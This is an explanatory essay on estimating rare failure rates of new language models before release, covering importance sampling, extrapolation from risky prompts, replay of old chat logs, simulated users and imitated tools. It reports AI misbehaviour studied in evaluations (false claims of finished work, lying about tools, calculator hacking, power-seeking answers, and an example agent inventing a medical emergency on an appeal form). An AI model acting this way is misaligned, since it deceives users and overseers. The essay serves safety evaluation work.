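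The unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the real model can. To ensure this, Angell and colleagues can mix the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or word fragment). In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also tested it on flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each, and it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling.

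These tests don't establish how accurate the method is for much rarer replies. Angell and colleagues left out prompts for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. Even finding none in 10,000 samples only puts an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the probability, by the rule of three. Angell and colleagues nevertheless give some far lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion.

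Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, could check much smaller probabilities because they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They made the unsafe version by changing the model's weights and tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates using 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* found no cases when they tried it on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

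These results are impressive, but the two models in Yang and colleagues' tests have only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the presence of a token is much easier to check than dishonesty. Longer replies also make importance sampling harder. A reply's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences between the model sampled from and the model being evaluated can make the weights vary wildly. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They give a formula for models that do, such as the GPT-5 models in OpenAI's replays, but have not tested it.

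*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which doesn't use the unsafe version. It generates several partial replies with the real model and moves the sampling budget towards the more informative ones as they develop. This helps only if an unfinished reply contains some sign of how it will turn out.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

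Estimates of how likely each prompt is to cause harm can also help a developer forecast the risk from prompts it hasn't sampled. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample usually rise predictably as the sample grows, so a developer can use a small sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one.

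Suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−4. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The developer should therefore expect a sample of 100,000 prompts to include one that causes the failure about once in every 60 attempts, even though the riskiest prompt in the original thousand caused it only about once in 10,000.

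Jones and colleagues do this by giving each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. If Q(n) is the score that only 1 in n prompts exceed, then for large n:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extends the line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

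Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and they used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

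A smaller test used repeated sampling to check for useful instructions, however they were worded. Its forecasts of whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also tested a setting closer to ordinary use. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants with different jobs and personalities, then measured how often each assistant chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that would increase its power. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any assistant would give a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no assistant in the sample had favoured the misaligned answer, the cases where a developer would most need a forecast.

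OpenAI's replay generates one reply per prefix, which shows whether the failure occurred but not how likely it was, so it does not produce the data this method needs. The developer would have to generate many more replies to the most worrying prefixes, or use importance sampling as Angell and colleagues do. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, the same size as the step from a million replays to a billion messages. They have not checked forecasts at the scale of a billion messages because generating the queries would cost too much.

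The top ten scores may also come from the wrong part of the traffic. If they all belong to ordinary English questions about medicine, the line may stay smooth over a long range even though a Faroese question fails every time. Wording alone can also greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia was less than one in a million, but for one paraphrase of that request it was 19%.

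### Estimating how much is still unseen

The methods so far need a description of the failure, or at least a grader that recognises it. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, instead estimates how often kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet will occur. It does this by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If N_1 is the number of these and N is the size of the sample, the chance that the next item will belong to an unseen kind is about:

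N_1 / N

Suppose an audit of a million replays finds 200 bad replies. People sort them into 120 invented facts, 50 false claims of finished work, 24 lies about tools and six that are each the only example of their kind. Since six of the 200 are one of a kind, the next bad reply has about a 3% chance of being a new kind of failure. That is 6 per million replies, or about 6,000 a day at a billion messages a day.

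The formula works because a kind rare enough to be missing from the sample is likely to appear only once if it appears at all. For a kind with probability p, the chance of exactly one appearance in the sample is N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1). The chance that it is missing from the sample and then appears in the next item is p × (1 − p)^N. Dividing the first expression by N makes the two almost equal, and summing over all kinds gives the estimate.

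The estimate covers all unseen kinds together, and does not show how many there are or whether they are harmless. It also depends on how people sort the replies. If they put all six oddities into one "other" category, N_1 falls to zero and the problem seems to disappear. The audit must also notice bad replies that appear only once, which is a much stronger requirement than Williams and colleagues' assumption that it will notice a kind that appears ten times.

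### The traffic behind each estimate

All these calculations assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. The rule of three gives an upper limit on r(X → Y), the failure rate on the old model's traffic, but it does not directly limit r(X), the rate after release. In the stratified example, if dose questions grew from 0.1% to 1% of messages, the overall failure rate would rise tenfold without any change in the model. The Good–Turing estimate applies to the next reply only if its prefix comes from the same traffic as the other prefixes.

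Jones and colleagues state this assumption but do not test what happens when it fails. They hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, but note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for more capable models. To forecast risks for unseen queries, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 paraphrases, using 30% for measurement and 70% to stand in for deployment. A random split makes the two sets alike, and most of the original requests probably had paraphrases in both.

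Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* how much an estimate can depend on the choice of inputs. They constructed artificial distributions of prompts and measured how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method finds the prompts with the worst answers, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats the process. If one prompt in ten passes each of four stages, the final probability is 1 in 10,000. They could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 tests, but the results differed substantially between prompt distributions. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

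Reweighting can't correct for an input that the log could never have contained, because its weight D_Y(h)/q(h) is zero.

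## When users and uses change after the logs were taken

When a new model replaces an old one, people go on asking for many of the same things, but they also start asking for things that nobody asked of the old model. The failure rate after release depends on both kinds of conversation, and replay covers only the first. Call an input covered if it lies within the support of the old model's traffic, so that D_Y(h) is above zero. Let u be the share of the new traffic that falls outside this group, and let r_new be the candidate's failure rate on that share. The rate after release is then:

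r(X) = Σ D_Y(h) × [D_X(h) / D_Y(h)] × p_X(h) + u × r_new

The sum runs over covered inputs only. The factor in square brackets is an importance weight, which makes a prefix count more if it becomes more common after release. A developer who knows the new proportions can calculate the whole sum from replays. The logs contain no information about r_new, and before release the developer can only guess at u.

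Suppose replay finds 10 failures per 100,000 replies, and 2% of later traffic is of a kind the logs do not cover. Assume that the covered inputs keep their old proportions and that the simulation and the grader are perfect. The covered 98% then contributes 0.98 × 10, or 9.8 failures per 100,000 replies. The other 2% contributes nothing if the model never fails there and 2,000 per 100,000 if it always does. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to about 2,010 per 100,000.

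The top of that range is unlikely, since few models fail every time at a whole class of tasks. But a failure rate of 1% on the new inputs would triple the overall rate, to about 30 per 100,000.

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives the same range for any random sample with missing outcomes. He separates sampling error, which comes from having a finite sample, from the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. More replays reduce only the sampling error. With 200,000 replays and 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the covered rate runs from about 6 to 15 per 100,000. With 20 million replays and 2,000 failures, it narrows to between 9.6 and 10.4 per 100,000, but the uncovered 2% could still add up to 2,000 per 100,000.

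Even a tiny uncovered share, u, matters when the failure is rare. A developer who assumes nothing about the new inputs can be sure that a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 will at most double only if u is no more than about 1 in 10,000.

### What the estimate assumes about missing inputs

Recommender systems have a similar gap if the old system never showed certain films to certain viewers. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the standard reweighted estimate is then wrong by exactly the average score the new system would get on the missing choices. The same calculation applies to replay, although the logs are missing inputs rather than actions, so a reweighted replay estimate is too low by u × r_new.

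The error arises because the reweighted estimate counts every missing choice as zero. The estimate tends to be too low when scores run from 0 to 1, because zero is the worst possible score. If scores run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible score, so a system that makes many choices missing from the log can look much better than it is. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a good system averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad system's choices are missing from the log, a learning algorithm may select it even with infinite data. In an experiment, the standard method did much worse when they shifted the scores from the 0 to 1 range to the −1 to 0 range.

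In the example above, the reweighted estimate of 9.8 failures per 100,000 assumes that the new model never fails on uncovered inputs, which is the best possible case. The plain replay forecast of 10 assumes that it fails on them exactly as often as on covered inputs, and the log supports neither assumption.

### Assuming that similar inputs fail at similar rates

An assumption about r_new can narrow the range, but it has to come from outside the log. One candidate is that similar inputs have similar chances of failure. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a new system into a part that the log can estimate and a part that it can't, and then put limits on the second part. Applied to replay, their main assumption is:

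|p_X(h) − p_X(h′)| ≤ L × d(h, h′)

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and L is the most the chance of failure can change per unit of distance. The assumption is about the chance of failure, not individual replies, which are partly random.

Suppose L is 50 per 100,000 and every new input lies within two units of a covered input with a failure rate of 10 per 100,000. The rate on the new inputs is then at most 10 + 2 × 50, or 110 per 100,000. With u at 2%, the overall rate lies between 9.8 and 12.0 per 100,000, whereas the earlier range went up to 2,010. If L is ten times as large, the upper end rises to 30. Khan and colleagues recommend varying the assumption in this way because it shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

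For language models, d is hard to choose. Khan and colleagues say it should be based on knowledge of the subject, but nobody has a measure of distance between conversations that reliably tracks the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. If d measures differences in meaning, L must therefore be very large, and the upper limit may be of little use. Khan and colleagues also know which people their log doesn't cover and can measure how far away they are, but a developer who hasn't yet released the model has to guess which new inputs will arrive.

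Stronger assumptions give narrower answers that fewer people have reason to believe, a general trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A developer can report the forecast under several values of L and u and let readers judge which values are plausible.

### Avoiding the gap or collecting new data

Sachdeva and colleagues also consider forbidding every choice that the log doesn't cover. For a chat model, this would mean launching without the new feature, which keeps u low but removes part of the reason for the release. Forbidding uncovered choices performed poorly in their experiments, probably because it often removed the best ones. Limiting how often the new system could make uncovered choices did well on both datasets. For a developer, that would mean opening the new feature to a small share of users first.

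A limited release also produces the missing data. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, propose live trials for actions the old log doesn't cover and using the log for the rest, to keep live trials to a minimum. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI similarly took prefixes from staff who were already using an unfinished version. Early users may not be typical, though, and a live trial can harm real users.

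Once some new conversations exist, the developer can measure how far the traffic has moved before grading a single reply. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user's inbox. One of their results, applied to a model whose behaviour stays fixed, gives:

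r(X) ≤ r(X → Y) + d_1(D_Y, D_X)

The distance d_1 is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two distributions. In the running example that difference is 2 percentage points, so d_1 is 4% and the limit is 4,010 per 100,000. This limit is looser than 2,010 because d_1 counts both the 2% of traffic that is new and the 2% that it replaced.

Nobody can estimate d_1 accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary data. Ben-David and colleagues therefore use a narrower measure, which counts only differences that a chosen family of classifiers can detect. The developer trains a classifier to tell old prefixes from new ones. If it misclassifies a share e_old of the old prefixes and e_new of the new ones, the estimated distance is:

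2 × (1 − e_old − e_new)

A classifier that can only guess gives a distance of 0, and one that makes no mistakes gives 2. If the classifier recognises the uncovered 2% perfectly but labels everything else as old traffic, its error rate on new traffic, e_new, is 98% and the distance is again 0.04.

A large distance is a reason to distrust the forecast, but a small one is weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable, because the classifier may miss a few unusual conversations in which the model fails badly. The guarantee for this narrower distance also includes an error term that the developer can't measure without graded replies from the new traffic.

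### Why the traffic changes

Changes in users and uses can alter the proportions of familiar inputs or bring in new ones. Williams and colleagues list new applications, third-party tools and connectors, world events, privacy changes and seasonal patterns as examples. A connector that lets the model read a user's calendar creates conversations that the old logs can't contain. The end of the school year mostly brings more questions of a kind that people also asked in other months. An epidemic can do both, because people ask more about familiar medicines and start asking about a disease that had no name when the logs were taken.

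Users' privacy choices can change the logs even if everyone keeps using the model in the same way. If many users withdraw permission for OpenAI to use their conversations, the remaining logs overrepresent the people who still allow it.

Users also adapt to the model itself, which OpenAI describes as a major concern with the method. People who hear that a new model is good at contract law will bring it more contracts. Users can also adapt within a single conversation, without knowing that anything has changed. A prefix from the second or third turn contains the old model's replies and the user's reactions to them. Suppose the old model answered every request immediately, while the new one first asks about the user's budget. After release, first messages will stay the same, but many second messages will state a budget, which few logged ones do, so later prefixes will differ from the logged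 ones.

Developers have to choose how far back to sample. A long period covers more kinds of conversation and more of the seasonal cycle, while the latest few weeks are closer to the conversations the new model will have. Williams and colleagues chose long periods, but their later analysis suggested that recent data might have been better. In that analysis, the median variation in failure rates from week to week under a single model was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with a new model.

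So a model doesn't have one fixed failure rate, even in a single product. Changing traffic explains only part of the variation, because OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because the data didn't cover enough of its time in use.

### Conversations that the logs leave out

Some traffic is missing from the logs even before users change what they do. The main study of deployment simulation left out temporary chats, attachments, enterprise accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

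The same formula applies, with u as the excluded share of all use. Suppose 30% of conversations fall outside the sample and fail at a rate of 40 per 100,000, while the sampled ones fail at a rate of 10 per 100,000. The overall rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19 per 100,000, almost twice the rate in the sample.

Checking the forecast after release doesn't expose this error if the developer filters the new traffic in the same way, because the forecast and the measured rate would both be 10 per 100,000. OpenAI's median error of a factor of 1.5 therefore applies only to replay's forecasts for the filtered traffic, and forecasts for other traffic could be more or less accurate.

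To apply the forecast to all users, the developer has to assume that excluded conversations fail as often as included ones of the same type. Manski calls this "missing at random" and points out that the observed data can't refute it. The assumption is doubtful here because people may choose a temporary chat when the subject is sensitive, and because an attached document gives the model far more material to misread or misreport than a typed question does.

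The developer has access to some of this traffic, unlike traffic from uses that don't exist yet, and better software may be enough to include it. Attachments were left out for technical reasons, and Williams and colleagues ran a separate simulation on about 120,000 pieces of Codex work by OpenAI's own staff. Traffic excluded because of contracts or privacy promises is harder to include.

### How much changed prefixes affected the GPT-5.4 forecasts

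Williams and colleagues measured the effect of changed prefixes for GPT-5.4 by also running it on its own users' prefixes. Each forecast error then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the error from changed prefixes, and the second is the error from the environment. These errors can cancel out. If old prefixes double the estimate and a flawed environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

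The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If changed prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8.4.

This is good news for OpenAI, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't collect future conversations in advance. The result is also better than one might expect, given that the logs ended almost six weeks before the measurement began and included the Christmas holidays. The study's GPT-5.2 conversations run from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and its GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March.

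An error of 2.5 is much smaller than an error of 21, but it is still larger than the change in most of the 20 failure rates between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so it could easily hide a real change or suggest a false one. The comparison is also weakest for calculator hacking, where the simulated environment performed worst. If the simulation suppresses this behavior, it does so with both sets of prefixes, and a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 leaves only a handful of cases to compare.

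Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that replay is robust to step changes in what a model can do. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same chat product, released about three months apart, and the sample excluded the coding agent and the API. Most people probably used both models in much the same way, so u was probably small, and u × r_new can then be small even if r_new is very high.

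For example, suppose a failure occurs 50 times per 100,000 replies on covered inputs and in 10% of replies on a new kind of task. If that task makes up 0.05% of traffic, it adds 5 failures per 100,000, and an estimate from the old prefixes is only about 10% too low. If the next release makes the task easy to find and its share grows to 5%, it will add 500 per 100,000, and the overall rate will rise about tenfold. The developer could not have predicted this rise from the small error at the first release.

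### Replaying chats from 2023 and 2024

WildChat, the public collection of older chats, is a harder test because its users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two to three years before the traffic that OpenAI wanted to predict. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

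The estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT logs (p = 0.00014). Williams and colleagues also used the old WildChat conversations to predict which of two models would do better in a given category, and these predictions were still right 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

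Sheahan and Carroll added o3 and GPT-5 to the test, which then covered five models and 19 categories of failure. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Some failures were very rare and others were about ten thousand times as common, so the estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but not to detect whether a rate has doubled.

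Because some failures are common in every model, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by their rates in WildChat and once by their rates in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the same rate in WildChat as in real use.

For ordinary chat, then, logs that are two or three years old can still produce roughly the right rates. Many failures evidently depend more on the model than on the details of the conversation. But the comparison doesn't measure how quickly logs go out of date, because WildChat differs from recent ChatGPT traffic in other ways. Its users knew their chats could become public and may have avoided private subjects. The extra error could come from the age of the conversations, the kind of people who took part, or both.

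Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Because the methods used such different inputs, one might conclude from this agreement that the choice of inputs hardly matters.

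Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine both scores. In that case, the agreement would be little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Outside researchers who use WildChat are further limited because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

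WildChat did worst on failures related to agentic use, in which a model uses tools and works through a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group: false claims of finished work, promises to work in the background, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. They report that "raw multiplicative errors" were about 37 times larger for these six categories than for the others.

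That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. An error factor can't be smaller than 1, so errors 37 times larger would mean an average factor of at least 37 for the six. Yet Sheahan and Carroll report an average of 3.6 for all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, including these six. They don't explain how they calculated the 37. It might refer to the difference between the estimated and real rates, which would tend to be larger for these categories because several are common. A separate test based on the probability of the real outcomes also showed significantly worse estimates for the six categories, so the gap is probably real, though its size is unclear.

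The formula predicts a gap there. Most WildChat conversations are short and contain little of the tool use and multi-step work where these failures tend to appear. The real rates in this test also came from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are much less common than in Codex, so estimates from old chats would probably be even worse for a coding agent.

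## Tasks that earlier models were never given

People rarely ask a model to do something they know it can't do. If a model can draft emails but can't send them, its log will contain almost no requests to answer a whole inbox. A successor that can send them will receive such requests, which add to u, the uncovered share of new traffic.

The log also contains few examples of the later stages of tasks that people did attempt. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the old model gets each step right 90% of the time and has to stop at its first mistake. It reaches step 50 in about 0.6% of attempts. A candidate model that gets each step right 99% of the time reaches it in about 61%. Situations that arise only near the end of the task are therefore about a hundred times rarer in the log than they will be after release, and the few in the log probably come from the easiest tasks.

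### How requests change as models improve

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied a random sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person working without AI. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take eight hours, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

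These figures count users rather than requests, so they don't give u directly. Someone who sends more requests is more likely to include a long one, even if the mix of requests stays the same. But if all users were alike, each would have to send about 14 times as many requests to explain the whole rise from 2.1% to 25.6%, so requests have probably become longer too. Better models, more practised users and an influx of new users could all have contributed, and the data can't separate their effects.

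The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares usage data for Claude, Anthropic's model, from before and after the company launched web search and a Research mode. Internet research tasks rose from 0.003% to 0.27% of use, which Anthropic links to the Research mode. A sample of 200,000 conversations would include about six such tasks from the earlier period and about 540 from the later one. A developer replaying the earlier logs would therefore have had almost nothing to test the new mode on, and none of the six would have contained its search results.

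Some of the changes were in familiar work. The share of tasks that involved writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that involved debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. A developer can correct for this shift by reweighting, because the old log contains thousands of examples of both.

Other evidence suggests that people don't change their habits quickly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Across all users, simple fact-finding fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. But changes across the whole population were about three times as large as those in individuals, mainly because newcomers used the chatbot differently from earlier users. Old logs may therefore describe existing users fairly well for some time but miss the people a new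 model attracts.

A new model may also disrupt users' habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and suggests that the switch may have led them to explore again. An agent that can act on a user's behalf is a bigger change than a better chatbot, so the Bing Copilot results may understate how much requests will change.

People's requests also depend on what they believe a tool can do. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes first-time users who typed only the first step of a task because they thought they had to give the agent one step at a time. The agent then treated that step as the whole task. Logs from these users contain smaller requests than the old model could have handled, and the requests may grow as people learn, even without a new release.

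### The old model's half of the conversation

Even if users never changed their behaviour, a new model would still create new prefixes, because every prefix after the first message includes the previous model's replies. Write u_1, u_2 and so on for the user's messages and a_1, a_2 and so on for the replies. The chance that a conversation with model Y begins with a particular prefix h is:

P_Y(h) = Π P(u_i | earlier turns) × Π π_Y(a_i | earlier turns)

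The first product describes the user and the second describes the model, where π_Y is the probability that Y writes a given reply. For the candidate, π_X replaces π_Y. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that learn from logged conversations, between the distribution of histories that the old model produced and the one that the new model would produce.

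The developer has both models and could in principle reweight each prefix by the ratio of the two second products, but the weights would be useless for all but the shortest replies. If X gives each token of Y's replies a probability just 5% lower than Y did, a prefix with 600 tokens of replies gets a weight of 0.95^600, or about 4 in 100 trillion. A handful of prefixes whose replies happened to be relatively likely under X would determine the whole estimate.

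The two histories can separate when, for example, a user asks for help appealing a parking fine. The old model can only write, so it drafts a letter with gaps for the date and the reason. The user fills these in and asks for a firmer tone. In replay, the candidate receives the conversation up to that request and writes a firmer letter with no failures.

The candidate can also browse and fill in forms. After release, it answers the same first message by finding the council's online appeal form and offering to submit it. The user agrees. The form asks for the grounds of appeal, which the user has not given. The candidate invents a medical emergency and submits the form. The old log contains no message accepting such an offer, because the old model never made one. Replaying the user's first message would therefore end at the offer, before the candidate fills in the form.

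Old replies can also make a candidate look worse. Suppose the old model falsely claimed to have checked the council's rules. In the replay, that claim appears as the candidate's own earlier statement, and the candidate may build on it even though it might never have made the claim itself.

### How much a borrowed history matters

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when one model continues another's conversation. The simulated user's requirements change or conflict as the conversation goes on. In one scenario, a beginner's Excel stock list grows into a system for several shops, and the user then asks for a timetable to build it all within a couple of months. The model must reject the timetable to pass.

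Researchers selected scenarios that one model passed and another failed, each in its own conversation. They then gave the failing model the passing model's conversation and had it write only the last reply, as in replay. The failing model passed in 62.5% of cases. Passing models given a failing model's conversation failed in 60.4% of cases. When models continued their own conversations from an earlier run, no result changed.

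Average scores barely show how results change in individual cases. On 200 matched cases, models passed 32.5% when they wrote only the last reply to a supplied history and 36.5% when they talked to the simulated user throughout. But changes in individual cases cancel out only if they are about equally common in both directions, which won't be true when one model is clearly better than the other.

Suppose the old model passes 40% of scenarios and the candidate passes 60%. Only the candidate passes in 30% of scenarios, and only the old model passes in 10%. If a borrowed history reverses 60% of these disagreements and changes nothing else, the candidate loses 18 percentage points and gains 6, so its pass rate in replay is 48%. A real improvement of 20 points then looks like 8. The same effect would make a candidate that is worse than its predecessor look better than it is, which is the more dangerous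 error before a release.

The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary chat. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, and they designed its scenarios so that the last reply depends heavily on earlier turns. For GPT-5.4, every kind of changed prefix, including those with different earlier replies, caused errors of a factor of about 2.5 at most.

Small averages can hide large effects on single conversations in other tests too. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a simulated user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. In 48.4% of those with a pass-or-fail result, at least one of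 these replacements turned the failure into a success. Each conversation had several chances to succeed by luck, so this figure probably overstates the influence of any one reply.

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) rewrote the character's side of five long role-play conversations and had four models continue them. Improving the character's earlier replies raised the average score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worsening them lowered it by about 0.13. The user's messages were the same in every version, so the difference came from the character's replies, but five conversations are too few to establish the size of the effect.

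### Simulating the user as well

Williams and colleagues tried to remedy this by letting the candidate build its own history, with another model playing the user. They report no meaningful improvement in these preliminary trials, but give no figures. One reason may be that many chats are short, so there is little old history to replace. A small gain would also have been hard to detect because the simulated environment introduced much larger errors.

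The simulated users may also have been unconvincing. Zhu and colleagues showed a judge a real person's next message and a simulated one and asked which was real. When they instructed a general model to play the person, the judge chose the simulated message 18% of the time. When they trained a separate model on each person's conversations, the figure was 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They had about 1,000 messages from each of five volunteers, far more than most users write in the few weeks a log might cover. Even a model that perfectly imitates how someone talks to the old model may not predict how they would react to the new one.

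Simulated users can still be useful in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that an assistant trained in conversations with a simulated user did better than one trained to write single replies to logged prefixes. It suggests that training on single replies does not encourage the model to ask clarifying questions, because their benefit comes only in a later turn. The assistants were also tested with simulated users, which may have favoured the one trained with them.

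OpenAI's result for several simulated turns is weak evidence about agents. A chat ends after a few exchanges, but OpenAI notes that a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. Each result affects the next call, so early differences have many more steps over which to grow.

Old replies don't always affect agents more, however. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of human work. Many of the biggest jobs therefore begin with no old replies, and the candidate can choose its own steps from the start. The hard part is then supplying realistic responses from the files, programs and websites it uses.

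### Imitating the tools

The developer can't connect an unreleased agent to live systems, because it might leak data or damage something, and usually can't rebuild every system as it was on the day of the original conversation. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools by writing the response that each of the agent's commands would probably have produced.

They tested this on about 120,000 pieces of Codex work by OpenAI's own staff, sampled from the part of the traffic for which they had a complete record of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 also imitated the tools. Take an invented job, in which an employee asks the agent to find out why a nightly sales report keeps failing. The imitating model had four aids:

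- The record of the original run. If GPT-5.5 opens the same error log as GPT-5.4 did, it gets the same contents. The record also preserves accidents such as a service that was briefly down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need nothing outside the code can run for real.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
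- Read-only access to network services, so that the imitating model can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a discriminator, again based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

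This large improvement matters because the environment caused most of the largest errors in the chat forecasts. But the same model served as both imitator and discriminator, so it may have overlooked the mistakes it tends to make when imitating. A response can also look real and still be wrong. If the imitated tool reports that a test passed when the actual code would have failed it, the candidate never has to choose between admitting the failure and hiding it.

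The original record helps less when the candidate takes a different path, because it contains only the responses to the old model's commands. Suppose GPT-5.4 fixed the sales report by correcting a date format, but GPT-5.5 attributes the fault to the customer database and tries to change a table that the old run never touched. The container may hold the report's code but not the live database, and read-only access can show the table only as it was before the change. The imitating model has to invent the result and stay consistent with it whenever the candidate looks at the table again. If it invents a success where the real system would have refused permission, the replay won't show how the candidate responds to the refusal.

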